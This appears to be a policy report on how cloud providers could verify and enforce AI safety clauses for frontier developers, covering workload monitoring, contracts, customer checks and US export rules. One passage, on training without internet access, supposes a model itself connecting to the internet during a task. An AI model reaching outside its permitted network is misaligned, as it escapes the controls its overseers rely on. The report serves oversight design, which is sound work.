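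The largest tests used only eight chips at a time, so the accuracy figure may not hold for a cluster of 29,000. But large clusters have features that small ones lack. Heim and colleagues expect frontier training to keep tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular patterns of traffic between them and little to the outside world. Rahman and Tajdari also cite measurements from Microsoft's cloud in which inference used less power than training.

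Power readings can also come from outside the chip. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo (2026) used a probe to measure the current flowing to a single Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, his program separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. This might one day help the landlord of a leased data centre. But a building's electricity meter adds together the power use of thousands of chips, and Gargiulo's experiment does not show that anyone could separate one chip's use from the total.

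Outside measurements matter because an inspector may not be able to trust the chip's own readings. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) notes that current chips offer little trusted data about their use, and proposes timing small test calculations to see how busy a chip is. The problem is less serious for a cloud provider checking its tenants than for a government checking a lab that owns its machines, because the provider controls the hardware and usually the software that manages it.

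*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that as training and inference converge, they may also lose the distinct signatures that set them apart. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and a program adjusts its weights according to how well they score, so much of the work resembles ordinary use. The paper adds that models can gain ability from extra computation during use, which a rule about training alone would not cover.

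Heim and colleagues therefore suggest combining automatic checks with customer declarations. The customer would state what it intends to do with a large cluster, and the provider would compare that statement with its readings. Staff would require an explanation if the two disagreed, for example if a customer declared inference but the readings showed weeks of training activity. Even if a customer correctly declared training, the comparison would not show whether the training was safe.

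### Encrypted computing and confidentiality

Cloud providers promise not to look at customers' data without permission, except when they need to maintain the service or the law compels them. Some now back up that promise by offering confidential computing, in which the chip runs the customer's program in a protected area that the provider's staff and software cannot read. Nvidia's H100 and processors from Intel and AMD have this feature.

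Confidential computing hides the contents of a developer's workload from the cloud provider, but most providers had already agreed not to inspect them. The provider can still count the chips, measure their power use and see how much data enters and leaves. Depending on how the manufacturer designed the protection, the provider may lose some detailed readings from inside the chip, which could make it harder to tell training from inference.

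The same hardware could give a cloud provider evidence that it cannot get today. A protected chip can produce a signed statement about the program it ran, which another party can check without seeing the rest of the customer's data. A developer might use this to prove that it ran a particular evaluation and got a particular result. Heim and colleagues caution that nobody has fully validated these techniques in commercial use. Proof that a test ran would also not establish that the test was good, so someone would still have to choose the evaluation and set a passing score.

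A provider learns things that developers want to keep secret, even without reading code. Labs usually hide how much compute they use for each model, and McCandlish acknowledged that disclosing Anthropic's figures hurt the company competitively. A cloud that classifies workloads could estimate such figures. An integrated cloud's parent company may be competing with the developer whose data the cloud holds.

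A developer might therefore share a confidential safety report more readily with a neutral cloud. Any advantage may be small, since Anthropic already runs much of its work on Google's and Amazon's machines. An integrated cloud could also let an outside auditor read the report and pass on only the result.

### One developer on several clouds

When a developer trains a model on one cloud and serves users from another, the second cloud has no billing record of the training. It could learn the size of the run only from the developer, from the first cloud or from an auditor with access to both.

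Heim and colleagues recommend that providers keep records in a common format and measure a customer's rate of computing as well as the total. A provider can use the rate to spot a frontier-scale cluster even when the provider's own share of the work stays below the threshold. Providers also meter the data entering and leaving a cluster, and the timing and volume can suggest whether machines elsewhere are working on the same job. Rahman and Tajdari cite an argument that providers could detect a run spread over several of them if each could reliably classify the work on its own machines.

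A cloud could also check the developer's own records. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each AI company keep a database of all its computing, listing the type of work and the chip-hours for every job. The database was designed for verifying a slowdown in AI development, but a cloud could compare the entries for its own machines with its bills to the developer. An auditor who saw every cloud's bills could check that the database was complete.

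Dean and Larsen argue that extra auditing measures could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies had strong reasons to misreport. If that means 6 percent of a company's total compute, the error for OpenAI at the end of 2025 would have been about 104,000 H100s, more than three times the 29,000 needed for a 10^26 FLOP training run in 100 days. Such an audit could show how a lab divides its compute overall but miss an entire large training run.

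### Verified ownership

A cloud provider can check a customer's declared owners by comparing company registers with records it already holds, including the customer's legal name, its bank details and the locations its staff log in from.

Company registers may list a holding company without showing who controls it, and some countries publish very little. Banks sometimes commission outside reports on who really owns a high-risk client. A cloud provider could afford to do the same because it has so few customers at frontier scale. Much of the information is already public for a company that has filed for a stock market listing, as Anthropic has.

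A cloud provider might discover a breach when an investor the developer never declared appears in a court filing, or when an unknown company starts paying the developer's bills. A strange payment or login would not prove a breach by itself, since companies change banks and employees travel, but it would give the provider a reason to ask. The provider can check only its direct customer. If Microsoft rented machines from a neutral provider and sublet them to a developer, the provider would need Microsoft's help to identify that developer.

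### Protection of model weights

A cloud provider can directly test whether it is meeting its own obligations under the clause on weights, because it controls the locks, firmware and network and knows which of its employees have entered a data centre. It can also see whether the customer has switched on the provider's encryption and access controls.

A cloud provider cannot see whether an engineer has kept a copy of the weights elsewhere or whether the developer's own software has a flaw. To find out, an auditor would need to inspect the developer's systems, interview staff and test the defences. The auditor should also examine the provider, which has a reason to play down a theft that its mistake made possible.

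An inspector can find breaches such as unencrypted storage or too many people with access before anything goes wrong. A theft might show up as an unusually large transfer out of the cluster, but developers also move large files when they back up a model or send it to another cloud, so the provider would have to ask the developer what the transfer was.

Heim and colleagues judge that ordinary good practice by both the cloud provider and the developer probably protects model weights from most opportunistic thieves but is almost certainly inadequate against government hackers. A clause that required only current industry practice could therefore be easy to verify but give little protection against such hackers.

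### No live internet access during frontier training

After a series of incidents, OpenAI announced in October 2026 that its frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). OpenAI described its safeguards in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The work stops automatically if OpenAI's monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

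A cloud could turn this practice into a contract term. The threshold and deadline in this example are invented:

> While the customer trains a model using more than 10^25 FLOP on this service, the training machines may exchange data only with addresses that both parties have approved. The provider shall block and log every other connection and notify the customer of any attempt within one hour.

A rule restricting network connections during training is one of the easiest training rules for a cloud provider to check, because the provider runs the network. It can see where a connection goes and how much data passes through it, even if encryption hides the contents. It can also block the connection, so it does not have to rely on the developer to obey.

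The rule needs a list of approved addresses because training machines usually need outside connections so that engineers can log in and the cluster can load data and save copies of the model. An approved address may belong to the developer's own network, and the cloud cannot see what that network connects to, so an auditor would have to confirm that it does not give the model a route to the internet. The developer would also have to declare which machines are training a frontier model, and the cloud could compare the declaration with its own workload readings.

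The clearest breach would be a logged connection between a declared training machine and a public website. It might result from a mistake in the network settings, or the model might have made the connection itself while carrying out a task. The provider could see the time and destination in the log, but the developer would have to examine its own records to find the cause.

### Evaluation before release

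A cloud provider can check that it has received the independent evaluator's report, that the report is dated before the release, and that the evaluator is on an approved list. It can also learn about most releases from developers' public announcements.

A cloud provider has to rely on the evaluator for almost everything else. It cannot tell from power use or network traffic whether a model can help someone build a weapon, and it ordinarily cannot confirm that the model on its machines is the one the evaluator tested. The evaluator could record a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and the developer could use confidential computing to prove that the released model matches it. Developers update their models often, so the contract would also have to define how large a change requires a new test.

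Developers are starting to produce material that such a clause could use. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations to verify safety practices and report incidents. They would have access similar to what Anthropic's internal risk teams have. A cloud provider could accept their findings without seeing the underlying data, although the plan does not make the evaluators answerable to Anthropic's cloud providers.

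OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be safety cases, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI calls that standard an aspiration. A cloud provider could ask for the document before supplying the chips. The check would then come earlier, when refusing service would not disrupt a finished product.

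The easiest breach to prove would be a public launch for which the cloud provider had received no report. A report that described the wrong version of the model would be harder to detect. If the evaluator used a weak test, the developer might comply fully with the clause and still release a dangerous model.

### From warning to suspension

A cloud provider that suspects a breach has several options short of closing the account. It can ask for an explanation, as a bank does when a payment looks suspicious, or send a warning with a deadline to fix the problem. It can also refuse to supply more chips while it investigates. Heim and colleagues list stronger measures, including stopping a particular job, reducing the customer's compute and imposing a fine. The final steps are to suspend all service and report the customer to the authorities.

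A cloud provider's response should depend on how strong the evidence is as well as how serious the breach is. An unusual power reading might justify a question, while repeated connections from a training cluster to the internet could justify stopping that cluster at once. Heim and colleagues recommend a process for appeals and corrective action as part of a government scheme. A private contract would need a similar process, particularly if the provider relied on an automatic classifier that sometimes raises false alarms.

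Stopping a training run delays the developer and costs it money but has little immediate effect on the public. Developers save copies of a model as it trains, so they can usually resume from a recent one. A ten-day suspension of the 29,000-chip run described above would waste 290,000 chip-days, a tenth of the run's total.

Suspending the entire account could also shut down products that people already use. A company that had built its customer service on the developer's model would lose that service without having broken any rule, and a hospital might lose a tool its staff relied on. The developer could move its users to another cloud only if it had spare capacity there.

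A contract could limit this harm by requiring separate accounts for training and public services, so that the cloud could suspend one without the other. That would not help if the breach concerned the public model itself. The cloud normally cannot pick out one model among a customer's workloads, but the developer could replace the model with an earlier version that had passed its evaluation. The contract could give the developer a short deadline to do that before the cloud shut off the machines, although a dangerous model would remain in use until the deadline passed.

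## What do cloud contracts demand of AI developers today?

Clouds' general terms for renting out chips ban crime, malware and other familiar abuses, but contain almost nothing about how a developer should train, test or release an AI model. CoreWeave, the best-known neutral cloud, publishes terms about as strict as Amazon's. But large customers negotiate their own contracts, and CoreWeave has given up the right to cut off OpenAI for breaking its use policy.

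### Banned uses

Most cloud providers publish an acceptable use policy, which lists what customers may not do. The Amazon Web Services policy (AWS, 2021) prohibits six things: illegal or fraudulent activity, violating other people's rights, promoting violence or other serious harm, child sexual exploitation, attacks on computer systems, and spam. None of the six prohibitions mentions AI. Google Cloud (2025) prohibits similar things, including terrorism, child abuse and fraud.

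Microsoft's policy for its online services, including its Azure cloud, forbids customers from copying the weights of AI models out of the service. This rule protects the models that Microsoft offers but doesn't require developers to guard their own. Microsoft also restricts uses in which a failure of the service could kill or injure someone, but that rule covers outages and defects in Microsoft's products, not dangerous abilities in a customer's model.

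Among clouds without a lab, Akamai (2026) bars unlawful uses and any material that it reasonably considers "inappropriate". Fluidstack's *Acceptable Use* (2025) also bars use for any unlawful purpose. CoreWeave's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2021) is more detailed and also bars content that creates a risk to public safety or health. CoreWeave might argue that this ban covers a model able to help someone build a weapon. But the ban sits among rules on violent and abusive content, and CoreWeave wrote it more than a year before ChatGPT appeared.

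Amazon could stretch its terms in the same way. Its customer agreement lets it suspend a customer whose use poses a security risk to "any third party" or could expose someone to legal liability (AWS, 2026). That would plainly cover a developer whose model was carrying out cyberattacks, but probably not a developer that had skipped an evaluation. Clauses this broad leave Amazon to decide case by case, with no published standard for developers to meet.

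### Identity and security

A customer needs only a valid email address and a means of payment to open an AWS account. AWS (2026) also requires customers to give accurate and complete information when they register. Under CoreWeave's *Terms of Service* (2022), customers declare that they are not in a country under US sanctions or on a US list of prohibited parties, and CoreWeave's use policy forbids them to hide their identity. Neither company's general terms require customers to disclose who owns them.

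Cloud providers may check more than their terms require, and CoreWeave can identify OpenAI without a register. The gap in the terms matters more when a little-known company wants a few thousand chips, enough for a 10^25 FLOP training run. Such a company could give its true name and pay its bills without revealing who controls it.

The security duties are also light. AWS customers must take "appropriate action" to protect their accounts and content, which might include encryption, for example. CoreWeave asks for strong passwords, trustworthy staff and prompt notice of security incidents that affect its platform. A developer could meet these terms without encrypting its model weights.

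### Evaluation, inspection and suspension

AWS's general terms, Microsoft's use policy and CoreWeave's published terms do not require a developer to evaluate a model, declare a large training run or report a dangerous ability. They do give the clouds some power to investigate. AWS can ask a customer for information about its content to verify that the customer is complying with the agreement. CoreWeave may read any information that it reasonably believes it needs to enforce its terms. This right is broader than AWS's, but CoreWeave has no duty to use it.

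A cloud provider with its own AI lab may compete with its customers, so it has an extra reason to reassure them about how it uses what it learns from them. AWS promises not to use a customer's content, or usage data tied to the customer's account, to compete with that customer's products.

The standard terms are strictest about suspension. AWS can suspend a customer as soon as it gives notice, and can end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice. CoreWeave can suspend or terminate service if it decides in good faith that a customer broke the use policy, even by accident. But Microsoft commits to suspending service only as far as is reasonably necessary, usually after giving notice.

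AWS and CoreWeave can also change their published terms at any time by posting a new version, so AWS could add an evaluation requirement and apply it at once to every customer on the standard agreement. Microsoft keeps its terms fixed during a subscription, so it would have to wait for each customer to renew or buy a new one.

On published terms alone, CoreWeave is roughly equal to AWS. It more clearly bans customers from hiding their identity and has a wider right to inspect, but AWS can drop a customer without giving a reason. These differences have little to do with AI safety, and the Akamai and Fluidstack bans don't suggest that clouds without labs are stricter about safety.

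### Models sold through a cloud's catalogue

Cloud providers also sell access to finished models through online catalogues. The provider runs the model, and the customer sends it requests. The terms for this service are much more specific than those for renting chips.

Microsoft's code of conduct for its AI services, last revised in April 2025, requires customers to test their applications thoroughly and continuously and keep them under human oversight. Customers must also tell people when they are dealing with AI and give users a way to report abuse. The code bans 21 kinds of use, including social scoring and imitating politicians' voices. Customers need Microsoft's approval to use some models.

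A shop that adds a chatbot to its website through Azure must keep testing it. A developer that trains its own model on rented Azure machines has no such duty under Microsoft's general terms, even though its model may be far more capable. Amazon makes a similar distinction. Its Responsible AI Policy applies to the AI and machine-learning services AWS provides, so a developer that trained a model with Amazon's machine-learning tools would probably fall under the policy, while one that rented plain servers would not.

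Part of the explanation is that when Microsoft runs a model, it can check customers' requests and the model's answers for banned uses, as it does for many models in its catalogue. It can't do this when customers run models on machines they rent. Microsoft also has more at stake when a model carries Microsoft's brand or appears in its catalogue.

Some catalogue terms come from the model's developer. Customers who use Grok through Azure must follow its developer's use policy, and Microsoft gives the developer the right to enforce that policy directly. Other terms protect the cloud's business. Microsoft generally forbids customers from using its generative AI services to create training data for models that have largely the same functions as its own. Clouds can evidently write precise rules for AI developers when they have a reason to.

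### Two contracts from one neutral cloud

Published terms apply to customers that accept them without negotiating. Frontier developers spend enough to negotiate their own terms, which outsiders can seldom read. When Anthropic signed a multibillion-dollar deal with CoreWeave in April 2026, the companies declined to disclose precise financial terms, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave’s AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026).

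Two of CoreWeave's contracts are partly public because the company filed them with the US securities regulator. Its *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI dates from May 2025, and the one with Meta dates from December 2023. Both filings leave out prices and many deadlines. The table compares the two contracts with the terms CoreWeave offers everyone.

| Question | Published terms | Meta | OpenAI |
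|---|---|---|---|
| Can CoreWeave change the use policy? | Yes, by posting a new version | Arguably, because the contract refers to the online version | Not alone, because the contract refers to an attached version |
| Can it suspend service for a breach of the policy? | Yes, at its discretion | Only on narrower grounds, such as protecting its network | No |
| Can it terminate for such a breach? | Yes | Yes, if the breach is material and Meta fails to fix it | No |
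| What usage data can it collect? | Any information it reasonably needs to enforce its terms | Statistics on use, if they do not identify Meta | Statistics on its own service, if they reveal nothing confidential |

CoreWeave can suspend OpenAI's service for nonpayment, agreed maintenance, or events outside CoreWeave's control, or when a law enforcement order or a regulator's binding demand requires it. If OpenAI uses the service unlawfully or breaks the use policy, CoreWeave's "sole remedy" is an indemnity, meaning that OpenAI covers the cost of claims that others bring against CoreWeave. The contract expressly rules out termination for such use.

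The contract's general limit on damages does not apply to the indemnity, so a disaster on CoreWeave's machines might still cost OpenAI a great deal. But OpenAI would pay only if someone sued CoreWeave, so releasing a model without an evaluation would not by itself require OpenAI to pay anything under this clause.

Suppose CoreWeave wanted OpenAI to accept the evaluation clause described at the start of this report. Adding it to the online use policy would have no effect on OpenAI, because OpenAI's contract refers to a fixed version. If OpenAI agreed to add the clause to that version, CoreWeave still could not withdraw its chips after a breach. The two companies would have to put the clause in another part of the contract, where an uncorrected material breach can justify termination. Even after termination, CoreWeave would have to keep serving OpenAI for a transition period.

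The contract also restricts the technical checks CoreWeave can make. CoreWeave may record how much capacity OpenAI uses and watch for security events, but its statistics must not be enough to reveal OpenAI's confidential information. A program like Rahman and Tajdari's, which recognises training from a chip's power and memory readings, might breach that limit if it exposed OpenAI's research plans.

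OpenAI must tell CoreWeave within 72 hours of learning about a security incident that affects CoreWeave's service, systems or confidential information. If someone stole model weights through a flaw in OpenAI's own software, the theft might affect none of these, and OpenAI would then arguably have no duty to report it to CoreWeave.

CoreWeave has a stronger position with Meta. Violating the use policy breaches the contract, and if CoreWeave terminates over a material breach, Meta owes the fees for the rest of the term, minus what CoreWeave earns by renting or selling the machines to someone else. The contract also lets Meta leave if one of its direct competitors buys CoreWeave. This gives CoreWeave a commercial reason to stay independent of Meta's rivals, but it doesn't make CoreWeave's terms the same for every developer.

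CoreWeave's terms therefore differ even among its own customers, and owning a lab cannot be the reason, since CoreWeave has none. OpenAI's bargaining power is a likely explanation. Two months before the contract, OpenAI had agreed to buy up to $11.9 billion of service and to receive $350 million of CoreWeave stock. But the contracts are also 17 months apart and cover somewhat different services, so CoreWeave may have changed what it offers large customers. Its agreement with Anthropic might show which explanation is right, but it is not public.

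### When clouds have enforced their terms

The best-known cases of cloud providers cutting off customers involve companies other than frontier AI developers. The social network Parler rented servers from AWS. On 9 January 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, AWS told Parler that it would suspend its account the following night. AWS said that over several weeks it had reported 98 posts that encouraged violence, and that Parler had no effective way of removing such content.

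Parler sued, arguing that AWS owed it 30 days to fix any breach and was treating it worse than Twitter, another Amazon customer, where users had also posted violent messages. AWS replied that it did not host Twitter's main feed. On 21 January, Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order AWS to restore the service. The agreement at the time allowed AWS to terminate immediately whenever it had the right to suspend. Parler returned in February on another host.

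AWS can still suspend a customer at once, but its power to terminate immediately after a suspension is now narrower. Its current agreement generally requires that the problem be impossible to fix or remain unfixed for 30 days. The Parler case shows that a cloud provider will act quickly against a small customer under intense public pressure, but it is weak evidence of what AWS would do to a developer that, like Anthropic, has committed $110 billion to it.

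On 25 September 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some storage and AI services for a more powerful customer, a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. It had opened a review after the Guardian, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported in August that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft continued to provide other services to the ministry.

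Smith said that Microsoft had not looked at the customer's content. Its staff relied on business records, including billing data, which showed that the customer used storage in the Netherlands and AI services. These records helped support an accusation that others had made. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings off Azure soon after the newspaper's first article and planned to use AWS. If that is right, Microsoft's enforcement pushed the customer towards another cloud and may not have ended the surveillance.

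Google and Amazon may have less freedom to enforce their terms in Israel. Since 2021 they have supplied cloud services to the Israeli government under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract. In October 2025 the same three outlets reported, from leaked documents, that the contract bars the companies from suspending or restricting Israel's access, even if its use breaches their terms. Google has maintained that the ministries using Nimbus agree to follow its terms of service and use policy. Both could be true if the policy applies but Google cannot enforce it by cutting off service. The full contract is not public, so this exemption is known only from reporting. The similar exemption that CoreWeave gave OpenAI is public.

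### Nvidia's conditions on the clouds it supplies

In late 2026, clouds themselves faced terms from a supplier. Nvidia sells chips to many "neoclouds", younger companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that mainly rent out AI hardware. Demand exceeds supply, so a neocloud that loses its place in the queue cannot easily get chips elsewhere.

*Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia had said it would not sell to customers that rent more than half their chips to Chinese firms. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the reported threshold as at least 51 percent of revenue from outside China. A cloud could meet one threshold and miss the other, because the first counts chips, the second counts revenue, and customers pay different prices.

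CNBC, which Stan cites, reported a stricter condition based on two anonymous sources. They said companies selling Nvidia's chips would refuse to supply a neocloud if it rented any of the resulting capacity to Chinese firms. Nvidia did not immediately respond to CNBC. The sellers may have chosen this condition themselves, because a US export rule on renting chips to Chinese companies had taken effect a week earlier.

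The condition closest to a know-your-customer check is also unconfirmed. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, relays a report in The Information that neoclouds must name their customers and state how much capacity each one needs before Nvidia allocates any chips. Nvidia can reportedly take the chips back if the data centre they were meant for falls behind schedule. Nvidia declined to comment and has not published the requirements.

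Nvidia has acknowledged that it chooses which clouds to help. It has disclosed potential commitments of up to $32 billion to buy from neoclouds. These commitments take effect only if the operator secures finance, installs the equipment and wins Nvidia's approval. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in November that the company would be "disciplined and selective" in its support, according to Faisal.

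If the reports are accurate, Nvidia and its sellers set common conditions for many competing clouds within a few weeks, without a new agreement among the clouds. Just as quickly, thousands of Nvidia's B300 chips came onto the market, many originally meant for data centres serving Chinese firms, and the price of renting a B300 fell by about 7 percent in a month. The export rule probably caused much of this, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the suppliers' conditions.

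A chip supplier could in principle pass safety terms down the same chain by selling only to clouds that require evaluations from their customers. None of the reported conditions requires evaluations. They concern who rents the chips and whether the data centre will be ready, which a supplier can check without knowing anything about a model.

Nvidia's influence is also limited. Google and Amazon run much of their AI work on chips they designed themselves, and the reported demand for customer lists applies to neoclouds. The demand would therefore mainly burden clouds without labs, while Google could keep supplying its own lab with its own chips. Nvidia also has a conflict of interest because it owns shares in CoreWeave and Nebius. While it keeps its requirements private, their competitors cannot tell whether it holds those two companies to the same conditions.

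## What customer checks does the law require of clouds?

US law requires some data centre operators to find out whether a large customer belongs to a Chinese company. It does not require clouds to verify who owns an American AI developer or to ask how any developer tests its models. In December 2026 Microsoft, which runs an integrated cloud, called on the US government to require large clouds to check their customers.

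### Know-your-customer checks in banking

American banks have kept records for the government since the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, and Congress strengthened their duty to check identities after the attacks of September 2001. When a company opens an account, the bank collects its name, address and taxpayer number and verifies them against documents or databases. The bank must also identify everyone who owns at least 25 percent of the company and one person who controls it, such as its chief executive.

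The bank then assesses how risky the customer is. It asks what the business does and what payments to expect, and looks more closely at customers with more opportunity for crime or corruption. A bakery might expect to deposit a few thousand dollars a day. If it starts wiring $200,000 a week abroad, the bank has to investigate. If the bank suspects a crime, it generally has 30 days to file a report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a unit of the US Treasury, and it must not tell the customer. Banks also report cash transactions above $10,000 even if they don't look suspicious, and it is a crime for a customer to split up deposits to avoid that report.

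The law sets these duties for every bank, so a customer cannot escape them by changing banks. Government examiners inspect the banks and can penalise them. TD Bank still left 92 percent of its transaction volume without automatic monitoring for six years. It pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion. Prosecutors blamed the bank's efforts to limit compliance spending. A cloud provider could neglect required checks for the same reason, even if it had no AI lab to protect.

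### How Egan and Heim would apply the checks to compute

Egan and Heim's 2023 scheme would apply most of this structure to both American and foreign customers whose use of compute passes a threshold, and providers would report high-risk customers to the US government. Egan and Heim wanted the government to set the threshold with the industry's help and revise it over time, so that it kept covering frontier development without burdening ordinary customers.

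At the time, a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced chip could often rent the same chip from a cloud. Egan and Heim wanted customer checks to help close that gap, and reports to give officials early warning of a sudden advance in AI by a developer they had not been watching. They added that the government would need staff able to run the scheme, and that other countries would need similar rules, or customers could avoid it by renting abroad.

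Clouds would have fewer customers to check than banks, because very few rent compute at frontier scale, but they would find it harder to decide what counts as suspicious. A bank sees the amount, sender and recipient of each payment, and investigators have had decades to learn what money laundering looks like. A cloud sees mainly how much computing a customer does and in what pattern. It might reasonably question a small property company that suddenly rents 5,000 chips, but OpenAI would not look suspicious renting 50,000.

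Customer checks are most useful against unknown or disguised developers, but the safety terms mainly concern well-known companies. OpenAI, for example, would pass an identity check every time. If it then released a model without testing whether the model could help build a weapon, an identity rule would not require the cloud to report it.

### The January 2024 proposal on foreign customers

On 29 January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud providers to check their customers' identities. Every American provider of infrastructure as a service, whatever its size, would have had to find out whether each customer was American or foreign. For foreign customers, it would have had to collect the name, address, means of payment, contact details and IP addresses, identify any beneficial owners, and verify the customer's identity. Foreign companies that resold American cloud services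 would have had to run the same checks. Providers would have had to certify their procedures to the department every year.

A second part, on AI, would have required a provider to tell the department within 15 days of learning that a foreign customer was training a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The report would have covered the size and dates of the training run and the customer's cybersecurity practices. The department would also have been able to order clouds to refuse or restrict accounts from particular foreign customers or countries.

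The two parts of the proposed rule rested on different presidential orders. Donald Trump signed the order behind the identity checks in January 2021. The requirement for training reports was based on Joe Biden's October 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The department took comments until 29 April 2024 but had issued no final rule by September 2025, when Ramzanali published a draft bill that would have required it to finish the rule. Microsoft called for compulsory checks in December 2026, which suggests that the rule is still not in force.

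Even if the rule were finished, it would do little to make terms uniform among frontier labs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta are American, so a cloud would only need to establish that they are. An affiliated lab would face the full checks only if it were foreign. The proposal also did not cover a company's use of its own machines, since it dealt with accounts that customers open.

### California's SB 1047

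SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, would have covered American customers. The bill is best known for its duties on developers, but a separate section covered anyone operating a "computing cluster", meaning closely connected machines with a combined peak of at least 10^20 operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100s counting 16-bit operations, which are common in AI training, or 50,000 counting simpler 8-bit ones.

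The operator's duties would have begun when a customer used enough compute to train a "covered model". The bill's main definition of this was a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost above $100 million. The operator would have recorded the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and assessed whether the customer meant to train such a model. It would have repeated the assessment each time the customer used that much compute, recorded the IP addresses the customer logged in from, and kept records for seven years in case the state's attorney general asked for them.

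The bill would also have required the operator to be able to promptly shut down all the machines a customer was using to train or run models. It did not specify when the operator had to use this power, so a cloud could have complied by installing the controls and never using them.

Under SB 1047, an affiliated lab such as Anthropic would have counted as a customer when it rented computing from Amazon or Google. DeepMind probably would not have, because it works on Alphabet's own machines, but the bill's duties on developers would still have applied to it. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, test for the risk of critical harm and, from 2026, undergo yearly outside audits. Cloud providers would instead have had to check each customer's identity and purpose and be able to shut off its computing.

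Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it regulated models by their cost and size, so it could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous. His veto also blocked the cluster duties, though he did not single them out. In 2025 he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents but does not require clouds to check their customers.

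### The export rule of November 2026

For years, American export law mostly did not cover cloud computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports, concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley explains the history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore legally rent chips to a Chinese company even if shipping them to that company would have required a licence.

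In January 2026 the bureau required customer checks for some chip sales to China. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* describes the rule, which let exporters apply to sell Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X chips there, with each application judged on its merits. The rule's text in the Federal Register requires the recipient to use "rigorous" KYC procedures to stop unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The applicant must also list remote users based in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries, or owned by companies based there.

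A broader rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers need a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also applies if a company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. Under export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot protect itself by declining to ask.

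Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which comes to about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s.

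That is a small cluster by frontier standards. At the sustained speed assumed earlier for training runs, 760 H100s would take a year to perform about 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10^26. So the rule will apply to many Chinese customers far below the frontier, which makes sense if its purpose is to limit China's total supply of compute.

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones that share work over a network, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting one connected cluster between two buildings. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with many sites consider keeping the machines that serve Chinese customers separate from the rest. It also identifies how compute is added up as a key issue for public comment.

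The rule is most like banking rules in that data centres have to keep watching their customers after they sign up. If a data centre buys chips for permitted customers and later starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold, it needs a licence at that point, even if it was not party to the original sale. Data centres that were providing such service before the rule appeared have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence, or they face future export restrictions. The bureau will decide applications case by case, so the rule does not ban the business outright.

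Operators must check customers' direct and indirect ownership and judge what some customers are doing. The licence requirement exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop. A cloud that wanted to rely on this exemption would have to tell a recommendation system from a language model. Software that can distinguish training from other work would not be enough, because companies train recommendation systems too.

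### Which data centres does the export rule cover?

The rule's summary refers to "overseas data centers", but its background section uses "wherever located". Export law usually applies when an item leaves the United States or changes hands in a foreign country. A chip that an American cloud buys and installs in Virginia does neither, so a Chinese company that rents it may fall outside the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) supports the narrower, overseas-only reading by describing the target as data centres in third countries.

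Congress has considered a more direct approach, the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau explicit power to control remote access to restricted technology as well as physical exports. Introl reported in early 2026 that the House had passed it 369 to 22, but the Senate also has to approve it. It had evidently not become law by November, since Wiley describes remote access as outside export controls until the new rule. This bill, too, concerns foreign adversaries, so it would not make clouds check American labs.

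The November rule also treats clouds differently according to nationality, regardless of whether they have an AI lab. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies based in the United States are exempt if monthly reports are filed. Microsoft and CoreWeave could both use that exemption for a data centre in Malaysia, but a British cloud such as Nscale could not.

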